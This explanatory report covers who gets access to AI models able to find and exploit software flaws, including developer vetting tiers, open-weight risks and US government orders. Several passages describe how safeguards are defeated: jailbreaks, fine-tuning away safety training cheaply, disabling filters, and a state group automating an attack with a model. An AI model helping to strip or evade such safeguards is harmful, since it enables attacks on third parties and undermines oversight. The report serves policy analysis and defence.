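# Who may use AI models that can hack, and who answers for their use

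## What cyber-capable AI models do, and what access and accountability mean

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Repairing software and breaking into it take much the same skill, so a model that finds a flaw in a clinic's booking system can help the clinic fix it or help a thief exploit it. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, drew up rules for who gets such models with their full capabilities, and the US government began to make its own rules. The dispute is over who should decide who gets access, and who answers for a decision that turns out badly.

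AI models have quickly become able to find and exploit software flaws. In April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance. By September, OpenAI had a similarly capable model on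 general release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

### From flaw to patch

An invented case shows what these terms mean. A small company sells booking software to 300 clinics. Patients log in to read their referral letters, and each letter has a number in its web address. The server checks that a patient has logged in, but the programmers forgot to make it check that the letter belongs to that patient. A patient who changes 4117 to 4118 in the address bar can therefore open a stranger's letter.

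The missing check is a vulnerability. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a long-established American centre that coordinates the repair of flaws, defines the word as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Here the policy is that patients see only their own letters. An exploit is a program or method that uses the flaw, in this case perhaps twenty lines of code that log in as an ordinary patient, count upwards from 1 and save every letter. The flaw is a zero-day until the company learns of it, because the company has had no days to fix it. The patch is the change that fixes the flaw, in this case by adding the missing check.

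Suppose a researcher finds the flaw in March. She reports it privately to the company and agrees not to discuss it publicly for now. The company reproduces the fault, ranks it against its other work, writes and tests a patch, and publishes the update with an explanatory notice. Then 300 clinics have to install it. Security people call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists its phases in the same order: discovery, reporting, validation, repair, publication and deployment. The aim is to keep attackers from gaining an advantage while systems are still vulnerable. Anthropic followed this practice with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Where a fix was still pending, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew at the time.

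Attackers can still exploit a flaw after the update that fixes it is published, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one, notice the added check and work out what was missing. If a clinic waits a month to install the update instead of doing it the same evening, its systems have a publicly known flaw for that month. AI makes the delay riskier. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), a government guide for people who defend networks, warns that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and advises organisations to plan as though attackers will get in.

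Suppose the researcher pastes the booking software's code into a cyber-capable model and asks it to find vulnerabilities. A thief with a copy of the code would type the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example, noting that "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be the start of a repair or of a break-in. A request for a working exploit looks more suspicious, but it isn't much better evidence of intent, because the company may need a demonstration before it believes the researcher's report, and many organisations pay professional testers to attack them.

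In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it offers to the general public, Anthropic tries to sort such requests into four categories by risk. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. Benign uses include fixing a flaw somebody has already identified. Between these are low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and high-risk dual use, which includes exploit development and penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission). According to Anthropic, whether high-risk work is legitimate depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Developers can seldom tell either from the text of a request, so they started asking for documents about the person.

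### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A developer can act on those documents only if it controls the model. It controls a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer runs or rents and which users reach over the internet. The developer can first control access through user accounts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, under which security professionals face fewer blocks, asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and organisations for a business registration number. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. OpenAI trains its models to turn down plainly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and it can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

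A blocking classifier backs up the refusals. It is a separate automated filter that stops requests or answers it classifies as dangerous, and it also stops a good deal of harmless work. Anthropic blocks a band of probably innocent requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At the launch in June, Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the caution was deliberate and that some legitimate security work would suffer (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

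The developer can use logs to review what users did. The October 2026 text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires members, by default, to let the company keep their data and to let people review what its automated systems flag. Finally, the company may narrow or revoke a member's access.

Determined users sometimes get past these controls. A jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards, can produce anything from a trivially rude reply to serious help with an attack. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* repeats an account from Anthropic that, late in 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used its own software and a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Still, the developer of a hosted model has some chance of noticing misuse and can then close the account.

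The developer of an open-weight model has no such chance. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the developer can then no longer monitor that copy, limit its rate of use, detect odd behaviour, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. The developer may release a filter with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as trivial for a user to disable.

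Refusals are only slightly harder to remove than filters, because they are part of the weights. A user can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on chosen examples, until it stops refusing. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated.

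The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model once it is released. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In 2025, after outside testers found that an update to the hosted GPT-4o had made it flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model can add accounts, filters and logs, but these apply only to its own customers.

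Developers can instead filter the training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Several experiments have done this with some success for biological weapons. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for hacking, where harmful and useful skills overlap heavily.

Open weights also have advantages for defenders. A clinic that checks its software with a hosted model may be sending its source code to the vendor, a risk the New Zealand guide mentions. If the clinic runs an open-weight model on its own server, the code stays there. Outside researchers can also study an open-weight model closely without asking its maker.

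### Whose access

Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at RUSI, a British defence and security institute, distinguishes kinds of "access" by who wants it. Governments want to see and assess a model, and US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview before release. Independent evaluators want to test whether a model is safe and secure, but nobody has settled how much access they need. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Defenders want to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and OpenAI set up Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for them.

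The main subject here is access for defenders. The other arrangements are discussed where they affect that access. On 12 June 2026, for example, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a stronger model, Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both for all customers, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described the frustration among security firms that had been using them. Anthropic has since restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

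### Fair, transparent, accountable

Hurel does not object to sorting users into tiers, but she complains that nobody has settled who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, or what recourse people have if they are refused a tier. These questions are close to the standards that matter for judging any access scheme.

A scheme is fair if it treats like cases alike on relevant grounds. The idea goes back to Aristotle, but it can't be applied until someone says which grounds are relevant. Two penetration-testing firms with the same certificates, kind of clients and security controls should get the same decision on access. But one of them might work in a country whose government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic counts that risk among its reasons for turning an organisation down. The firm may reply that Anthropic is punishing it for its location. Both accept the principle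 but disagree about whether this risk is a relevant difference between the firms.

A process is transparent if outsiders can see both its criteria and its outcomes. A developer might list every document it requires from applicants but not disclose how many it refuses, or from which countries. Executive Order 14409 fails on the criteria, in Hurel's view, because the threshold that determines which models it covers is classified.

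Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives accountability a narrower meaning than good conduct, which is how people often use the word. In his definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This report's standard is slightly stricter. Whoever decides on access must give reasons, be open to being overruled, and bear consequences for getting it wrong. Being open to being overruled is the hardest requirement to meet. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days, which is a real second chance, but the same company judges the new application.

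### Restriction and competition

Restriction means withholding a model, or barring whole classes of people from using it, as the main response to risk. Its supporters hope to delay attackers' access to dangerous capabilities. Competition means relying on rival developers, open-weight models and wide availability to protect people, without selecting users. Its supporters expect that defenders everywhere will fix flaws sooner if they all have good tools, and that anyone refused by one company will be able to turn to another.

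"Competition" can mean rivalry between firms or between countries, and the two can lead to opposite policies. Competition between firms lets a researcher whom OpenAI refuses try Anthropic or download an open-weight model, whereas competition between countries may be a reason to keep the best models at home. When it announced Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies must hold a decisive lead in AI. Hurel thinks shutting foreigners out could backfire by pushing other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. She points to Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

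The two responses also affect each other. Anthropic wants Fable 5's filter to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Each time a rival releases a stronger model, the case for blocking that work gets weaker.

Developers faced the question of whether to restrict access in 2019, over a much weaker model. That February, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version instead, and compared the decision to debates about responsible publication in cybersecurity. In May it moved to what it called staged release, giving everyone a medium-sized version and sharing the largest ones with selected partners in AI and security research.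 It released the medium version partly because it judged that many others could already train a model as good. The full model followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it conceded that motivated people could copy such models without any release. It is unclear whether the delay gave people time to prepare or whether there was little to prepare for. Hurel treats the gated releases of 2026 as a consolidation of the practice that began with GPT-2, and the two are similar, including in their use of selected partners. But OpenAI staged GPT-2 mainly by the size of the model, and after nine months anyone could download all of it. The 2026 programmes restrict access according to who the user is, with no commitment to lift the restrictions later.

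### Timeline

- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages.
- **Late 2025:** A Chinese state-sponsored group automates most of an attack on about thirty targets.
- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing.
- **2 June 2026:** The White House publishes Executive Order 14409.
- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic launches Fable 5.
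- **12 June 2026:** The US Commerce Secretary orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- **6 October 2026:** Anthropic splits its Cyber Verification Program into three access tiers.
- **15 December 2026:** Stricter login rules for the lowest of Anthropic's tiers are due to take effect.

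## Letting AI companies choose and vet the users

A company that trains a cyber-capable model is the first to decide who may use it, because nobody else has a copy yet. The case for leaving that decision to the company is mostly practical. The company has tested the model and knows which requests bring out its dangerous abilities. It can admit a hospital's security team within days, while a new licensing law might take years. If the team's account starts probing strangers' networks, the company can close it the same afternoon. A government would need the company's help to do any of this with a hosted model.

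### Matching access to the model and the defender

In 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, researchers proposed a method for choosing who gets AI tools for cybersecurity. Under this strategy, which they called differential access, the developer shapes access so that defenders gain more from the tools than attackers do. The researchers thought developers too often considered only how much harm a capability could do, and not which defenders could use it.

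One paper describes three approaches to deciding who can use a model that can hack. Under Promote Access, the developer releases the model widely, perhaps with open weights, and may subsidise defenders who adopt it. This suits a model that adds little to what attackers can already do. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its users are and controls which capabilities each of them gets. This takes more administration and may slow adoption. Under Deny by Default, only a few heavily vetted users get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

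The choice depends on what the model can do, what the developer hopes to achieve, and who the defenders are. The researchers rate defenders on maturity (how securely they could handle a dangerous tool) and criticality (how much everyone else depends on them). The maker of a popular operating system rates high on both. A small water utility may be critical but have no staff who could run such a model safely. In such cases, the operator of a very dangerous model could keep it in-house and carry out simulated attacks for others as a service.

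Even under Deny by Default, the researchers wanted some defenders to have access. Attackers can still get similar tools by using open-weight models a little behind the best, stealing a model, or, if they work for a large state, building one. A developer that refuses all defenders leaves them unprepared for those tools.

One of the researchers' sample schemes gives a small, trusted group of important defenders early use of a model to fix widely used software. Another gives many independent researchers monitored access to riskier abilities, such as writing exploits. Anthropic's first programme in 2026 looked much like the small-group scheme, and OpenAI's looked more like the other.

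### Fifty partners, or anyone who passes a check

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The company also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to its Mythos Preview model, which it had no plans to release to the public. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generates.

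Such a short list makes sense if a few organisations' software runs nearly everywhere. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the update also protects people outside Glasswing. Anthropic followed the same reasoning when it added about 150 organisations in June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

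Anthropic did not defend the short list as permanent. In its June announcement, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It said it was holding back from a general release because it lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise enough, and that to its knowledge no other developer had them either. A week later it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public, relying on the wide safety margin in its filters. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work.

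Members of the small group had also signed terms that limited what they could share about their findings. In May, Anthropic loosened those terms while lawmakers were pressing it to do so. In a letter reported by Quartz (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured.

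OpenAI argued for wide access. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted automated checks to let in as many genuine defenders as possible. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. If the user has passed the checks and has trusted access, the same model builds a deliberately vulnerable server and the code to attack it.

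The booking-software company in the earlier example shows the weakness of a short list. Its code serves 300 clinics, so it would never pass a test based on 100 million people, and no Glasswing partner has a reason to read that code. Microsoft could patch the operating system underneath, but that wouldn't add the check missing from the company's code. Under OpenAI's approach, the company's own programmers can apply. But each additional user is another account that a thief might open with convincing documents or steal from someone honest, and an AI developer can vet 50 organisations far more closely than 50,000. Also, if Anthropic was right that rivals would catch up within a year, every month that a defender waits for approval uses up a good part of the head start.

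By autumn the two companies' programmes had become much more alike. OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity initiative, in May, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). On 10 August it divided trusted access into two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Blue as access to general models, with fewer blocks, for defensive work such as malware analysis and code review. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity, and covers offensive work such as checking that an exploit works. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new specialised model, OpenAI wanted users to verify their identities and sign legal statements that their use was authorised, according to Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers*.

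OpenAI tightened the conditions again for GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November and released first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding exploitable flaws and staying within the scope that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) lists added safeguards, including stricter identity checks and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when a request looks high-risk. Red customers need separate approval for this model, and their own software can reach it only through approved network addresses.

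Anthropic, by contrast, was widening access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that the company was adding Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October, Anthropic merged that programme with Glasswing and opened three access tiers to applications. Google also limited the first release of Gemini 4 Argon.

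Anthropic and OpenAI now accept individuals for defensive work, accept only organisations for offensive work, and require a further approval for the most sensitive access. OpenAI also weighs each applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is close to what the 2025 researchers meant by criticality. This criterion is hard to reconcile with the company's objection to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves.

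The companies still differ over who gets their strongest models. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in every tier, even for individuals on paid plans, and varies how much the filters block. OpenAI gives Blue users the same safeguards as the general public on GPT-6.2 Astra and reduces refusals for them only on some other models, such as GPT-6 Sol. Some researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also offers $1 billion of subsidised access over six months, and groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers can register their interest.

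### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's published rules let an outsider work out roughly how an application to its programme would go. The table gives the main terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, simulated attacks | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
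| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Main evidence** | Identity and a description of the work | A record of professional testing | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| **Security controls** | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every 7 days; stricter from 15 December | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
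| **User limit** | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| **Target reply** | 2 days | 2 weeks, currently longer | None |
| **Reviewer** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

**Permitted work.** Many defenders need no approval, since Anthropic's public models will review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in a user's own source code. Defense Access is for people whose work the filters interrupt, but it leaves many blocks in place. In Anthropic's test of multistage attacks, the filters stopped 46 of 50 attempts at this tier and none at the Red Team tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) notes that Red Team members still can't deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data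 in every tier.

**Applicants and evidence.** An organisation submits one application through an owner or administrator of its account. For Defense Access, it confirms its identity, describes its security work and accepts the terms. Red Team Access requires more. A company's in-house red team, the staff who attack their own employer with permission, must show that the employer has a serious security programme. The evidence can be either a current certificate under a recognised security standard or a scheme that has been running for at least 12 months and pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The team must also name its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't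 enough.

Security controls are there because a thief who steals an approved account gets its approved abilities. Phishing-resistant login relies on something like a hardware key, which a fake login page can't copy. An access key (API key) is a long password that a customer's software uses to reach the model, and programmers often leave these keys where others find them. Until 15 December, Defense Access members may use keys that expire within a week. After that, they may use none. The rules for Red Team Access are less clear, because the application instructions call for replacing keys every seven days, while the set-up instructions for Anthropic's developer console require members to turn keys off.

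**User limits.** The limits of 75 and 25 users apply to a whole organisation, and in the developer console every administrator counts towards the limit. If an organisation exceeds its limit in the console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. At both upper tiers, an organisation may add only people from the team named in its application.

Anthropic has already changed its reply times once. An earlier October version of its rules promised a reply to all applications within seven business days. Anthropic now aims to reply within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and warns that high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. Applicants for an upper tier who qualify for a lower one can use the lower one while they wait.

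A security team may not want Anthropic to keep its data, because its prompts can describe unfixed flaws. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

**Client work.** Approval for a tier covers only independent bug hunting and work on an organisation's own systems. To work for customers, the organisation needs a second approval for each service or product. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the member's staff run the model and the customer sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products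 that let customers write their own prompts. A member that serves customers without this second approval risks removal from the programme.

Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application in depth with the US government. It considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power station doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already used.

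### A bug hunter and a small testing firm

Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in the clinics' booking software works alone and earns her living from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. She subscribes to a paid Claude plan and applies as an individual, which means applying for Defense Access. She passes the identity check, describes her work and links to her public bounty profile. She needs no employer or certificate. If Anthropic meets its target, she hears back in two days, and on an individual plan access turns on automatically.

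She can now use the model to study the missing check and confirm that it is a real flaw. Bounty hunting on her own behalf counts as internal use, so she needs no second approval. She runs into difficulty if the booking company won't believe her without a demonstration, because exploit development belongs to Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. It is unclear from the published rules whether the filter would accept a twenty-line script that saves every letter as validation of the flaw or block it as an exploit.

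She could set up a company. Anthropic asks established testing firms for any one of several proofs in the firm's own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. A one-woman company credited with a single recent discovery could therefore meet the evidence rule on paper. It would also have to meet the security controls and move to a business or developer account, and Anthropic warns that matching a category doesn't guarantee approval.

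OpenAI would treat her much the same way. To apply for Daybreak Blue, she would need to be 18, pay for a plan, verify her identity and buy at least one physical security key. OpenAI says a few individuals have Daybreak Red as an exception, but there is no form for requesting it.

A six-person penetration-testing firm that has been in business for two years and has no accreditation or CVE credit would apply under the rules for smaller firms. It must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past 12 months. A competent firm could probably assemble all that in an afternoon. The security controls may be harder to meet, because the testers must pass background checks and work on devices the firm controls, with limits on outgoing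 network traffic.

Anthropic aims to reply within two weeks but is currently slower. Meanwhile, the firm can have Defense Access if it qualifies. Even Red Team approval covers only the firm's own systems, but the firm makes its money by testing other people's, so it has to apply again for a managed service. In that application, the firm explains who will operate the model and what clients will receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. That takes about another week. If the firm had opened only six months ago, it would fail the one-year rule and need an accreditation or a CVE credit instead.

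OpenAI's Daybreak rules let approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which seems to describe this firm's business. But the same rules bar any use for customers or in customer-facing work, and OpenAI directs companies that want to do such work to a separate partner programme. A cautious firm would ask OpenAI whether its work is allowed before taking its first job.

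### A private company as gatekeeper

Critics object that a private company now decides, by its own criteria, who receives something strategically important. Axios described the two developers as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where an advantage that used to come from talent, data and infrastructure now also comes from access to models. In spring 2026, for example, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day of Glasswing. In its launch announcement, Anthropic told open-source maintainers how to ask for access but gave rival security vendors no way to do so. Anthropic itself treated the model as a matter of national security, which makes it odder that a company's partnership decisions should determine who has it.

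The practical case for letting the developer choose the users is much weaker than the case for letting it set the filters and watch the traffic, which an outside body couldn't easily do. Anthropic knows better than any outsider what Mythos can do, but it has no such advantage in judging whether a six-person testing firm is honest. Its evidence rules rely on accreditation schemes, professional exams and the CVE catalogue, and an outside body could read those documents just as well.

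Anthropic replies that the small circle was a first step. It says somebody had to choose while no safeguard was good enough for a general release, and that a public launch would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders. When it launched Glasswing, it also suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the best home for such large projects in the medium term, though it did not propose that this body choose the users. OpenAI relies more on the breadth of its programme, and points out that no contract or purchase guarantees anyone access.

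The October rules dealt with the part of the objection about getting access. A security vendor that Anthropic never invited can now apply, see what evidence it needs and know roughly how long a reply should take. There is also a tier open to the bug hunter, who had no place among Glasswing's large organisations.

Anthropic still writes the criteria, though, and can change them when it likes. The October version of its rules listed five factors that might count against an organisation, including the risk that a government could compel access and whether the organisation mainly served military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. The current version omits the list. If Anthropic still weighs these factors, a testing firm that works mostly for the police could no longer learn from the rules that its clients may count against it. Anthropic can also withdraw access over policy violations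 at its sole discretion.

Specialized Access is the only tier where anyone outside Anthropic, in this case the US government, takes part in the review. That leaves the decision less to Anthropic alone, but applicants have no target date for an answer, and the published rules don't cover the government's criteria or what happens if it and Anthropic disagree.

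## Letting government restrict release and approve users

The US government already helps review applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's most sensitive tier. Some people think a government should also decide when a cyber-capable model is released and who gets it first. The Trump administration moved a good way toward this in 2026. An order from its Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, and OpenAI held back the general release of one of its own at the administration's request. The administration published few rules for these actions, so people dispute both whether a government should have such power and how this one has used it.

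### The case for government control

Security agencies know things that companies can't find out. Suppose a hostile intelligence service secretly owns the six-person penetration-testing firm that applied for Red Team Access. The testers' certificates and the client reference are genuine, so Anthropic would probably approve the firm. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, might have read the owners' messages. It could then stop the approval with a phone call, without revealing how it knew.

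Agencies also see attacks made with many tools, while a developer mostly sees what people do with its own model. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be close. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

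Secret knowledge of this kind justifies only a limited role for government. An agency can warn Anthropic about one applicant and leave the company to judge the others, without having the power to keep a model from the public. And the government often learns what a new model can do from its developer.

A better argument for giving government power over release is that the people a bad decision would hurt have no say in it. If a developer releases a model too early and a thief uses it to attack the 300 clinics, the patients whose letters leak never had a contract with the developer and can't vote out its board, but they can at least vote out a government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, largely agrees. He wrote in a June essay that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, provided there are protections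 against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a harsh critic of the administration, also thinks presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

Governments have also long controlled goods with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares cyber-capable models to the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate their export controls. The comparison supports early oversight, but it is loose. Customs officers can inspect a laser at the border, while people can use a hosted model from anywhere without taking possession of it, and what it will do changes whenever the developer adjusts a filter.

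### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of it is about defending government and private networks. Section 3, which contains the provisions on releasing models, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

**The classified benchmark.** Officials must develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack, and set the threshold above which it becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy is useful because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities worry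 the government most, and developers could train a model to score just under the threshold. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether two equally capable models got the same treatment.

**Early government access.** The order calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect trade secrets and limit use and disclosure. The 30 days run up to the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order does not determine when, or whether, the public gets the model.

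Under the order, the developer and the government jointly choose which trusted partners get the model early. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for organisations to ask to be considered.

**The disclaimer.** Nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

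Section 2 of the order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A short list of big partners tends to miss such organisations. The section also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, although the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for this. Section 5 contains a standard clause saying that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that thinks its model doesn't belong above the threshold can't use the order to sue, and neither can a security firm left off the partner list.

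Anthropic and OpenAI had already voluntarily agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, access to major new models for testing before and after release. The order went further by having the head of an intelligence agency decide which models are covered, and by giving officials a part in choosing a company's first customers.

How voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to companies that refuse to join. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note for clients of the law firm Skadden, point out that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but that a company that does so may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service worries instead that a major developer might decline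 to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would attract thieves.

### A nationality rule that shut out everyone

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were poor before the order. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the effort in court. In the spring, the White House opposed expanding Project Glasswing. Anthropic expanded it anyway in early June and released Fable 5 a week later.

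On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that, by the company's account, told it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. One American hospital's account, for instance, might serve nurses and programmers from a dozen countries. American defenders therefore lost access too.

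Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as exporting it to her home country. The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

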